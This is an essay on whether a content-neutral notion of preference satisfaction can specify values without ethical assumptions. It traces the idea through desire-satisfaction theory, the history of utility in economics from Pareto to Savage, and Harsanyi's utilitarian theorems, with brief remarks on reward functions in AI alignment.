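# Can a content-neutral notion of satisfaction specify values without presupposing ethics?

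## The question and its terms

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use the concept of preference satisfaction to discuss what people value without first settling what is valuable. In its simplest form, a preference is satisfied when the state of affairs someone prefers comes about. Economists rank policies by preference satisfaction, some philosophers hold that a good life consists in it, and companies that train language models on people's choices between answers rely on something close to it. The definition is attractive because it leaves open what people want. How far this avoids ethical assumptions has long been disputed, because a concept can leave open what people want and still need an ethical claim before it can be used to decide what anyone should do.

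Suppose Ruth wants a garden behind her house, and Carl wants his neighbour to go bankrupt and leave the street. We can test whether each gets what they prefer in the same way, by finding out which state of affairs the person prefers and checking whether it obtains. Whether that state of affairs is pleasant makes no difference to the test.

Suppose a town clerk has time before the office closes either to approve Ruth's planning application or to call in an old debt that will bankrupt the neighbour. Each act would satisfy somebody's preference, so that fact gives her no reason to pick one over the other. She could satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted by strength, and then the neighbour's wish to stay solvent would probably outweigh Carl's wish. But the answer would depend on how many people on the street feel as Carl does, and she would have to supply the rule "count everybody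 and add up" herself, because the definition of satisfaction doesn't contain it. Or she could reject Carl's preference because it is malicious, but then she would be judging what he wants, which she hoped the definition would let her avoid.

### A state of affairs and a feeling

The everyday sense of "satisfaction" as a feeling is misleading here. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends what philosophers call the standard view, on which a desire that p (where p is some state of affairs) is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Farokhi Kakesh calls this semantic satisfaction and distinguishes it from agent satisfaction, the contentment or frustration the person feels. Either can occur without the other. If a fan wants a football team to win the World Cup and it does, the desire is satisfied even if the fan never hears the result. Conversely, a blindfolded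 person who wants chocolate cake may feel satisfied after eating something that only tastes and smells like it, though the desire remains unsatisfied. People can also get exactly what they wanted and feel let down.

Here, "satisfaction" means that what someone prefers is actually the case, and "felt satisfaction" means the feeling. If Carl wants his neighbour to go bankrupt and a friend falsely tells him it has happened, Carl has felt satisfaction but his preference remains unsatisfied.

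The usual argument for tying satisfaction to the state of affairs rather than the feeling is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. A machine can give a person any experiences for the rest of their life, and they won't know that they are on it. Someone who wants to write a great novel will seem to write one. Most people don't want to plug in, and the main reason, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is that they want to do things in the actual world. Desire theorists, who think that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, take this as support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a reply on behalf of hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain count. People get more pleasure when they pursue other things than when they chase pleasure directly, so hedonism itself can explain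 why it is useful for them to care about more than their experiences. Defining "satisfaction" by the state of affairs is therefore harmless as a choice of vocabulary, but claiming that such satisfaction is what makes a life go well means taking a position against the hedonists.

### Preference, utility, welfare and reward

A preference ordering ranks outcomes by which ones a person would rather have, with ties where the person doesn't mind either way. If the list of outcomes is finite, and the ranking covers every pair and has no cycles, then anyone can assign numbers to the outcomes so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. That assignment u is a utility function. For Ruth, u(garden) = 1 and u(bare yard) = 0. For Carl, u(neighbour ruined) = 1 and u(neighbour solvent) = 0. Only the order matters, so 50 and 3 would work as well as 1 and 0. Ruth and Carl each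 having a 1 doesn't mean that they want their outcomes equally badly, and a high number doesn't imply that anybody feels good. Economists and mathematicians had proved by the mid-1950s when such numbers exist and what else they can represent.

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from moral value. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question. The claim that welfare consists in satisfied preferences is therefore a theory, and it has well-known problem cases, including one from Derek Parfit. A traveller meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and comes to want very much for the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the traveller never learns that the stranger did recover.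 The traveller's preference is satisfied, but Parfit found it implausible that the traveller's life has gone any better.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood reviews the replies in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Some theorists count only desires for states that can't obtain unless the desirer exists. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but also a football fan's desire that the team win. Others require that the person be aware of getting what they wanted. On that version, a husband whose wife has a secret affair isn't harmed if he never finds out, though many people think he is. Still others accept that the traveller gains. The definition of satisfaction is compatible with all these replies, so it can't itself be a theory of welfare.

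In machine learning, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an artificial agent takes, and training adjusts the agent so that its expected total goes up. The programmer may choose the numbers to represent somebody's preferences or just points in a video game. Developers also train neural networks, called reward models, to supply the numbers, usually from human choices between pairs of outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises preferentism, its name for the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that developers should align AI with them. One thesis it attributes to preferentism is that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a "utility or reward function" can represent. But Ruth's utility function describes a ranking she already has, while a reward function shapes what an agent will come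 to do, whether or not its numbers match anything a person wants.

### Three claims of neutrality

People who call preference satisfaction neutral may mean any of three things, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for another.

The modest claim is that the definition is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't restrict what a person can prefer. The ranking can include anything a person prefers, such as that a promise be kept or that a dying language survive, and all objects of preference count alike. The preferences do have to fit together in a certain way, since someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no utility function, but this requirement doesn't limit what the preferences can be about.

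The claim that one can use the notion without ethical premises is bolder, and whether it holds depends largely on the use. A detective who wants to predict Carl's next move needs to know what Carl wants and believes, but doesn't need ethics. A friend who tells Carl that his life will go better once the neighbour is ruined adds a theory of welfare. The clerk who calls in the debt because Carl wants it adds a view about what she should do for people. Philosophers call such an addition an ethical presupposition when it is a claim about what is good, right or fair that one must accept before using the notion for a given purpose.

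Another claim is that acting on people's preferences favours no ethical view over another. The clerk would be making this claim if she said that she only carries out what the residents want and takes no stand herself. People who think malicious wishes deserve no weight would dispute it, as would those who think she should consider needs or rights instead.

These claims are easy to confuse, and the confusion tends to show in discussions of malicious desires. Heathwood describes two ways desire theorists handle such desires. They can count only idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if better informed, more rational or more reflective, and hope that Carl's malice would fade under those conditions. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always have that effect. He also reports a suspicion that theorists who expect it are unconsciously removing desires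 for things that it isn't good to get. If so, they are relying on a standard of goodness that doesn't come from desire. Alternatively, they can accept that the ruin benefits Carl and add that his desire is still open to moral criticism. This keeps the theory of welfare free of restrictions on content, but its defenders may have to deny that the benefit an act brings someone is always a reason to do it.

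Even with a settled theory of welfare, the clerk would still have no instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no such theory has direct moral implications by itself. Someone could hold a very elitist view of which lives go well and still believe that nobody may interfere with how others live.

### Expressing, identifying and justifying

The notion of satisfaction may also serve different purposes. Someone may want to use it to express in formal terms values that are already given, to identify from evidence which values a person has, or to justify values by showing that people ought to act on them.

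Values can be expressed badly even when nothing about the person is hidden. Carl's 1 and 0 look the same whether he has a settled conviction that his neighbour deserves ruin or a grudge he would drop after a night's sleep. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, similarly argues that utility functions and preference orderings make it hard to distinguish values from other signals. Another difficulty is the range of cases that the values must cover. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. Any specification of values for such a model therefore has to apply to cases nobody listed.

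Identifying values is harder than the definition makes it look, because people rarely state their preferences in full. In an example from *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019), Millie says she wants to drink milk, but she believes the only milk available is spoiled and leaves it in the refrigerator. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Since Millie isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, she has no desire that just any drinking of milk would satisfy, yet it is true that she wants to drink milk. They conclude that the standard view is false. Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view with a parallel case, in which a man wants a Persian rug for his living room and receives one made to hang on a wall, and argues that the problem arises because the sentence reporting his desire has two readings. Whoever is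 right, an observer can't tell from "wants milk" which states would satisfy Millie, and a builder can't tell from "wants a garden" whether Ruth would accept gravel and some pots. Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. If Carl buys up his neighbour's debts, he may want revenge, or he may only want the house.

Even a complete and accurate utility function for Carl would leave open whether to help him, because justifying that help requires a step from facts to values. "Carl wants his neighbour ruined" is a judgement of fact, even though it is about what Carl values, and evidence could show it to be true or false. "The clerk ought to help Carl" is a value judgement. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moral writers move without notice from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and he asked how one could follow from the other when they are so different.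 The usual lesson is that factual premises alone don't yield an "ought". For Carl, the missing premise would be something like "people ought to get what they prefer".

Some philosophers reject one form of the gap. They hold that being good for Carl is the same thing as being desired by him, so facts about his desires are already facts about his good. Heathwood lists this as one line of support for the desire theory. But the identity needs an argument, and the clerk has to consider more than what is good for Carl.

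### Three positions

The case that the notion is neutral rests on how little it requires. Nobody who uses it has to tell Ruth that gardens are worth wanting, and the same mathematics applies to a miser and a monk. In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey stipulated that "good" and "bad" would denote only what a given person desires and is averse to. People can add ethical claims afterwards without changing the notion. Defenders also point out that an official who replaces people's preferences with a list of worthwhile things has to decide what goes on the list. Even critics of utility functions often want neutrality. *Full-Stack Alignment*, for example, proposes aligning AI and institutions "without imposing a particular vision of individual or collective flourishing".

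Another argument treats satisfaction as a common foundation for ethics. To guide action, an ethical theory has to rank some actions or outcomes above others, or at least permit some and forbid others, and either can be written as a preference ordering. Kantians would put lying near the bottom, and utilitarians would put whatever lowers total welfare there. If every theory needs an ordering and an account of when the world meets it, then using the notion of satisfaction can't favour any of them. A related practical argument comes from people thinking about how to build machines that act well. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, a programmer can't just tell an AI to compute what is "right", because that is only a word and the AI needs a question it can compute. The entry's candidate is, roughly, what people would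 want if they knew more and reasoned better. The argument from orderings depends largely on whether being able to rewrite a theory as a ranking shows that the theory relied on the ranking all along.

Some think that using the notion already takes an ethical side. An official who lets preferences settle a matter has decided that preferences count, where others would have considered pleasure or desert, and she has decided whose preferences count and how much. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* defends the idea partly on openly ethical grounds: the account suits "our democratic impulses", counts everyone's preferences equally, and removes the justification for snobbery and paternalism. These may be good reasons, but a believer in rule by the wise would not accept them. An older objection draws on Aristotle, who thought that desire follows opinion, so that people want to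 write a great novel because they think it a good thing to do. Ruth likewise wants a garden because she thinks gardens are worth having. To tell her that the garden matters because she wants it is to offer a rival account of why things matter, and that account applies in the same way to Carl and the bankruptcy.

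## How economists removed content from utility, 1896–1954

Economists took pleasure and merit out of utility to explain prices, not to explain why things matter to people. A drug that ruins the buyer can still sell for a high price, and a theory of prices has to explain that sale in the same way as the sale of bread. But economists also advised governments, and they soon tried to use this notion of utility for that too.

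### A new word for utility

The word "utility" came into economics from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged actions and laws by the total happiness they produced. Many nineteenth-century economists followed him and thought of goods as giving people measurable amounts of pleasure. In 1896 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed replacing the word with "ophelimity", from a Greek word for beneficial. A thing has ophelimity if it can satisfy a need or desire, legitimate or not. Morphine isn't useful to an addict in the ordinary sense, because it harms him, but it has ophelimity because it satisfies his desire.

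Pareto wanted to keep "utility" for genuine usefulness to society, which he thought economists should study more, as the American economist Irving Fisher explained in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?* (1918). Fisher agreed that price theory needed a different term, since ordinary people find it hard to call an overcoat no more useful than a necklace. He had tried "desirability", but it suggests that people ought to desire the thing, and economists would have to apply it to whiskey and prostitution. He then proposed "wantability", measured in "wantabs", because people have wants "for evil as well as for good purposes". Neither word caught on, and economists kept using "utility" to mean something like ophelimity, so the technical term still sounds like praise.

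For Pareto, the new vocabulary was part of a wider separation of science from advocacy. In *The New Theories of Economics* (1897), he distinguished the economic results of strikes from the question of whether workers have a right to strike, and added that anyone dealing with a practical case must answer both. He also kept his claim about socialism hypothetical. He claimed to have proved that competing firms settle on the same proportions of land, labour and materials that a socialist government would have to choose "if it wanted to realize a maximum of ophelimity for its subjects". Three sentences later, though, he writes about what the government must do to obtain a maximum of *well-being* for its subjects. The morphine example shows that these are different goals, since a government that maximised ophelimity might keep the addict supplied.

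### From amounts to rankings

Ophelimity was still a quantity in 1896, and nobody knew how to measure it. By the end of 1898 Pareto had avoided the problem by starting from the combinations of goods that a person likes equally well.

Suppose Ruth doesn't mind whether she gets 2 rose bushes and 6 lilies, or 3 rose bushes and 4 lilies. If we plot all the combinations that she likes as much as these, we get what economists call an indifference curve. The formula u = xy, where x is the number of rose bushes and y the number of lilies, fits her answer, because both combinations come to 12. But u = (xy)² fits it equally well, with 144 for both, and so does any other formula that keeps her combinations in the same order. The rate at which she would give up lilies for a little more of the roses is also the same whichever formula we use. It is the ratio of the two marginal utilities:

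(∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y) = y/x, which is 4/3 at 3 rose bushes and 4 lilies.

If we replace u with an increasing function f(u), the top and bottom of this fraction are both multiplied by f′(u), which cancels. The rate of exchange therefore stays the same, while the "amount" of utility depends on which formula we choose. According to Cirillo, Pareto modeled his approach on mechanics, where physicists had found that they could do without the concept of force if they had a function whose derivatives showed the direction of movement. In 1934 the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on such rates of exchange.

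With this change, economists lost an argument for redistribution. Arthur Pigou, who established welfare economics as a separate field, had argued that moving income from a rich man to a poor man of similar temperament raises total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants in place of less intense ones. His argument assumes that an extra pound adds less utility the richer a person is. If the utility of m pounds is √m, going from £100 to £121 adds 1, while going from £10,000 to £10,021 adds only about 0.1. But if the utility is m itself, all sums of money are ranked in the same order and the two gains are equal. Rankings alone don't determine which scale is right, even for a single person.

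Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, directly attacked the comparison between persons in 1932 and again in 1938. He thought that neither observation nor introspection could show that the poor man gains more than the rich man loses. In the 1938 article he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejects Bentham's system because he believes he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he couldn't see how to refute him scientifically. Utilitarians themselves had disagreed about this. Drakopoulos (2022), in *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, quotes Francis Edgeworth, a utilitarian economist, as holding in 1881 that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgements. Drakopoulos notes that Robbins was willing to use them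 in policy as long as economists said openly that they were normative.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If nobody can test whether the poor man gains more, perhaps economists shouldn't assert it as science, but that doesn't make it a value judgement, because "his gain is larger than your loss" doesn't by itself imply that anyone should do anything. Drakopoulos traces Robbins's view to logical positivism, a philosophical movement that treated both ethical statements and untestable claims as meaningless, which would explain why Robbins didn't distinguish them. The economists who followed him no longer had a way to add Ruth's satisfaction to Carl's.

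Paul Samuelson wanted to go further and remove mental states from the theory. In 1938 he complained that even the analysis of Hicks and Allen showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His alternative, later called revealed preference, uses only what people buy. Suppose that a beer costs £2 and a pie £1, and Carl buys 3 beers and 2 pies for £8, although 2 beers and 3 pies would have cost £7. He has revealed that he prefers the first basket. If the prices are swapped the next week and he buys 2 beers and 3 pies, again for £8, although his old basket would now cost £7, he has contradicted himself. In general, if someone buys basket x when they could have afforded a different basket y, then x must be too expensive for them whenever they buy y. Samuelson derived much of the theory of demand from this requirement.

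But an observer who sees Carl break the rule can't tell from his purchases whether he is inconsistent or has stopped liking beer. The observer also can't tell from them what Carl believes he is buying, as with Millie and the milk she thought was spoiled. So an economist who wants to infer preferences from behaviour still has to assume something about Carl's mind.

### Numbers from gambles

By then utility seemed to be nothing more than an order. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who needed more than that for their theory of games, showed in the 1940s how to get it from choices between gambles. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Let L ≽ M mean that a person likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M that they are indifferent. In the form that textbooks now use, the axioms are these:

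- Completeness. For any gambles L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The person can compare any two.
- Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity. If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some probability p. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence. L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0. Adding the same chance of the same thing to both sides doesn't change the preference.

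The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If L gives each outcome xᵢ the probability pᵢ and M gives it qᵢ, then L ≽ M exactly when Σpᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σqᵢu(xᵢ). Any other function v for which this holds has the form v = au + b, where a > 0.

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, since the theorem lets us choose the two ends of the scale. Then

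u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

From this we can predict choices we haven't seen. The person will choose B over a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of C. A coin toss between A and B has a utility of 0.85 for them, because replacing B with the gamble they value equally gives a 0.85 chance of A and a 0.15 chance of C.

Suppose A means that every patient in a hospital ward recovers, B that half do, and C that none do. Someone who assigns these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 is kind. If A instead means that none recover and C that all do, someone with the same utilities is a sadist. Both people satisfy all four axioms, and the mathematics does not distinguish them.

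Rescaling makes no difference either. If v = 100u + 20, the numbers become 120, 90 and 20, and the gamble still equals B, because 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. Squaring the original numbers would preserve the order but not the choices, since B would be worth 0.49 and the gamble 0.7. The numbers therefore contain more information than a ranking, but they still don't allow us to compare people. We could multiply all of the sadist's numbers by a thousand without changing any fact about him, and he would then outweigh the saint in any total. When John Harsanyi set out in 1953 to build a utilitarian sum from such numbers, he needed further assumptions. The 0.7 also doesn't measure felt satisfaction. Someone who hates taking risks will give B a high number even if they expect it to please them only half as much as A.

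Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. Frank Ramsey had already sketched, in a 1926 essay, how to find a person's degrees of belief and utilities together, starting from a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself. Suppose Ruth doesn't care which way up a coin in a drawer is lying, and would as soon have a prize for heads as the same prize for tails. Then she must think the two equally likely, and we can use that one-half chance to begin measuring how much more she values one outcome than another. Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral", but he meant only that its truth makes no difference to this person. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms for choices between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can derive from them both a probability for every event and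 a utility for every outcome.

### Descriptions or norms

Some economists defend this neutrality by saying that choice theory is purely descriptive. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, treat maximising utility as another way of talking about choosing, and leave feelings and brain states to psychologists. Ken Binmore, a game theorist, warns against the "causal utility fallacy" of thinking that people choose A over B because A has more utility for them. On his account, the economist gives A the higher number because people choose it. Using the sadist's 0.7 in this way doesn't require approving of him, or even claiming that he is better off when patients die.

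As a defence of prediction this seems right, but it makes the axioms answerable to what people do. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that the axioms forbid. Savage set the problem out as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
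| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because half a million is certain, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because both are unlikely to win and 4 pays far more. But tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in 1 as in 2, and the same in 3 as in 4, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between 3 and 4 is identical to the choice between 1 and 2, so no utility function can fit both popular answers.

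Savage admitted that he had given those answers himself. He looked at the tickets again, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his mind about 3 and 4 instead of rejecting his axioms. He wanted the axioms mainly as norms for checking whether his own decisions were consistent. An economist who wants only to describe how people choose can't do the same, because a description that doesn't fit has to be changed or treated as only an approximation.

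Even if the axioms are norms, they need not be ethical ones, because we can hold that people ought to be consistent without taking a side on what they should want. The usual argument for transitivity appeals to self-interest. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have what they started with and three pennies less. This applies to cruel people as much as to kind ones. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), similarly treats "rational" as an evaluative word with no direct ethical counterpart.

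Yet some of the axioms exclude views that people hold on ethical grounds. Someone might want £100 but refuse any risk of killing an innocent person to get it. Let A be the £100, B no money and no death, and C the death. Continuity requires some probability p at which this person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. But they prefer B for every p below 1, and A when p is 1, so they have no utility function of this kind. Completeness excludes anyone who thinks a friendship and a career can't be ranked against each other. The axioms are content-neutral, but they limit how strictly a person may hold some preferences.

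We can often reconcile apparent violations with the axioms by describing the outcomes more finely. In Allais's problem, winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed half million may be worse than simply winning nothing, which would make the popular answers consistent with the axioms. The philosopher John Broome pointed out in 1991 that if we may split outcomes whenever we like, the axioms no longer exclude any pattern of choice. To prevent this, we have to say which differences it is rational to care about. That would be a judgement about the content of preferences, though a much weaker one than saying gardens are better than bankruptcies.

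### The Pareto principle as a standard

Economists who accepted Robbins's criticism but still wanted to judge policies were left with the Pareto principle, which avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In terms of rankings, x is better than y if everyone ranks x at least as high as y and somebody ranks it higher. If Ruth wants her garden and nobody else minds, approving her application is an improvement, however we scale each person's utility numbers.

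But almost every real policy makes somebody worse off. Carl's plan fails the test because of the neighbour, and any tax to fund a hospital would fail if one taxpayer objected. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks therefore proposed a looser test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a bypass is worth £900 to drivers and costs a shopkeeper £600 in lost trade. It passes, since the drivers could pay her £600 and keep £300. The test doesn't require them to pay, because Kaldor regarded compensation as a political question on which economists had no special standing. If they don't pay, the shopkeeper is £600 poorer, and anyone who still calls the bypass an improvement is weighing the drivers' gain against her loss. Drakopoulos accordingly counts the test among those that still implicitly compare people.

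The strict principle avoids this problem, but it too rests on a value judgement. If a change makes the richest person in town a million pounds richer, leaves everyone else as they were, and nobody there minds, it is an improvement by Pareto's test. An egalitarian who knows all the residents' preferences may still think the change makes the town worse because it widens the gap in wealth. The disagreement is about whether anything besides those preferences matters.

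Ian Little, an Oxford economist, objected in 1950 that people use words like "welfare" and "better off" to recommend things. An economist who says that a reform will increase welfare encourages people to support it, and can't avoid this by pointing to a technical definition. Mongin connects Little's view with emotivism, the theory that ethical sentences express attitudes rather than state facts, but we can accept the objection without accepting emotivism. If "better off" means only "has what they would choose", an addict who would choose more morphine is better off with it, and anyone who takes that as good news has added the premise that people's choices are good for them.

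Little didn't want economists to stop making such judgements. Mongin places him with Samuelson and Abram Bergson, who had proposed in 1938 to rank social states by a function of individual welfare. They defined Pareto superiority in terms of preferences, then added as a separate step the value judgement that a Pareto-superior state is socially better. This makes the ethical premise explicit, and anyone who rejects the premise can still use the definition.

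Some of Robbins's followers tried to do without the premise. In the late 1950s G. C. Archibald and others read "X is Pareto-superior to Y" as the testable factual claim that everyone chooses X whenever they have the choice. But Mongin replies that welfare economics loses its point on this reading. One of its main theorems is that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. People care about that theorem because such a state seems efficient, or free, or good for those in it, and each of these is an evaluation.

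### Making a value judgement and studying one

Economists usually separate fact from value by asking who makes the judgement, an idea that comes from the sociologist Max Weber. A scientist can study a trade unionist's values without sharing them, and on this view an economist's statement is normative only if the economist personally makes the value judgement that goes with it. Robbins's example was that economists can investigate the demand for pork without saying whether pork is good to eat. Most economists who allowed themselves some value judgements added that these are few, easy to spot and separable from the facts.

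Mongin rejects that addition and calls his own position weak non-neutrality. He accepts that some of economics is plainly factual, such as tons of cement and rates of income tax. But he claims that economists rightly make many value judgements, that some of these are hard to find, and that some can't be separated from judgements of fact. His best example is poverty. Suppose one economist says people with enough food, basic schooling and health care aren't poor, and another says they are poor if they can afford nothing more. They disagree about who is poor because they disagree about how bad it is to live like that. So we can't first settle the facts about poverty and then add the evaluation.

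Mongin also considers preference an evaluative concept. He suggests that to prefer X to Y is to believe that X is preferable to Y. Carl therefore makes a value judgement when he says that he prefers the neighbour's ruin. The clerk who reports his preference uses the same concept but makes no such judgement, because she doesn't assert that the ruin is preferable. The distinction between making value judgements and studying them holds in this case.

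It becomes less clear when the person's values are incomplete or contradictory. Weber thought that logic would be enough to turn a typical trade unionist's opinions into a consistent whole. But logic shows only that some of the contradictory opinions must be dropped, and Mongin suspects that social scientists tend to keep the ones they agree with. His example is Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no rule meeting a short list of conditions can turn every set of individual rankings into a ranking for society. One condition is that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow attributed this condition to Bergson, but Mongin finds no support for the attribution in Bergson's work, and thinks Arrow included the condition because he found it compelling himself. The example shows that economists can substitute their own values for those they are describing,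 but perhaps not that they have to. Arrow could have asked Bergson, and an economist can leave a trade unionist's ranking incomplete where there isn't enough evidence to complete it.

Mongin grants that the problem hardly arises for the invented consumers in economic models, who like pork or avoid risk because the economist has stipulated it. The saint and the sadist with their 0.7 are of this kind. A government adviser deals with real people and so has to decide what to count as evidence of their satisfaction. In *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, Baujard (2022) describes how this choice can undermine an openly stated ethical premise. Analysts may agree on a theory of well-being and then, because they can't observe well-being in that sense, measure something else, such as willingness to pay. If the two diverge, a policy can raise the measured total while people's lives get worse.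 An analyst who used willingness to pay would record a gain each time the addict bought morphine.

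## Deriving utilitarianism from preferences, 1953–1981, and the dispute since

By the early 1950s economists could use a person's preferences among gambles to assign them utility numbers, but they had no accepted way of adding one person's numbers to another's. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist then working in Australia, thought that preferences among gambles could also provide a way to add the numbers. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare later tried to derive the same sum from the meaning of the word "ought". If either had succeeded without ethical premises, a town clerk could have worked out what to do from the residents' preferences alone.

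### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi's first argument, which took up two pages in 1953, concerns an observer who must choose between states of society with an equal chance of being each member. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, explained that she must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so an observer who hates gardening can't discount Ruth's garden for that reason.

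Suppose the town has a small fund and two plans for spending it. Ruth's utilities are 1 for a full garden, 0.7 for gravel with some pots, and 0 for a bare yard. Carl, who has harmless wishes too, assigns 1 to a garage, 0.4 to a carport and 0 to neither. Under plan A, Ruth gets the garden and Carl gets nothing. Under plan B, she gets the gravel and he gets the carport. If the two sets of numbers share a scale, an observer with an even chance of being either person compares

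A: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

B: ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55

and picks B. She maximises average utility, which ranks outcomes in the same order as total utility as long as the number of people is fixed.

Harsanyi claims in his 1955 article, as quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, that this result follows "without any additional ethical postulates" if the observer is rational. The arithmetic needs no such postulates, but the argument also needs the premise that whatever such an observer would choose is morally better. Harsanyi granted in a footnote that this implies a particular ethical theory, on which moral judgements express only a person's impersonal attitudes. He contrasted these with "subjective" preferences. For example, a man might morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income and still fight for it because he gains from it. So Carl can agree that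 he would choose plan B if he didn't know who he was, and then ask why that should matter to him now that he does. Even philosophers who like this thought experiment disagree about its result. John Rawls argued that people in such ignorance would protect whoever ends up worst off.

### The aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi added an argument that doesn't need the observer. In the form that philosophers now usually discuss, it has three premises:

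- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The moral ranking of gambles, from better to worse, satisfies them too.
- If everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, it is at least as good, and if someone also likes it more, it is better. Philosophers call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

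The theorem says that the moral ranking then goes by

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is the utility function of person i and aᵢ is a positive weight. Nothing in the premises mentions adding people's utilities, so it may seem surprising that they rule out multiplying them, or looking only at the lowest.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from with two people and some fruit, and their proof works just as well for Ruth and Carl. Let W(r, c) be the moral value of an outcome that has utility r for Ruth and c for Carl, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ruth the gravel *and* Carl the carport, and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Ruth the gravel and tails gives Carl the carport. Ruth has an even chance of gravel in both, and Carl has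 an even chance of a carport in both, so neither minds which toss the town uses. By the Pareto premise, the tosses are equally good. The moral ranking obeys expected utility, so

½W(0.7, 0.4) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(0.7, 0) + ½W(0, 0.4),

and therefore W(0.7, 0.4) = W(0.7, 0) + W(0, 0.4). The value of helping both is the sum of the values of helping each alone.

It remains to find those two values. Ruth is indifferent between the gravel and a 0.7 chance of the garden. If Carl gets nothing either way, the Pareto premise makes these equally good for the town, so W(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, 0.4) = 0.4 × W(0, 1). If we write a for W(1, 0) and b for W(0, 1), we get

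W(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7a + 0.4b,

and the same steps work for any other pair of utilities. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ruth can occur together with any outcome for Carl. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on this from the start but stated it only in 1992. They consider it harmless, since ethical theory may consider cases that are merely possible.

### Where the ethics comes in

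Harsanyi acknowledged that his premises had ethical content. In another footnote to the 1955 article he called them "value judgments concerning value judgments", because they restrict which rankings of society anyone may hold. The Pareto premise has the clearest ethical content, since it makes the moral ranking depend only on how things are for individuals. It therefore excludes what he called the separate interests of a "superindividual state" or of impersonal cultural values. Someone who thinks a dying language is worth saving even if nobody prefers to save it will reject the premise.

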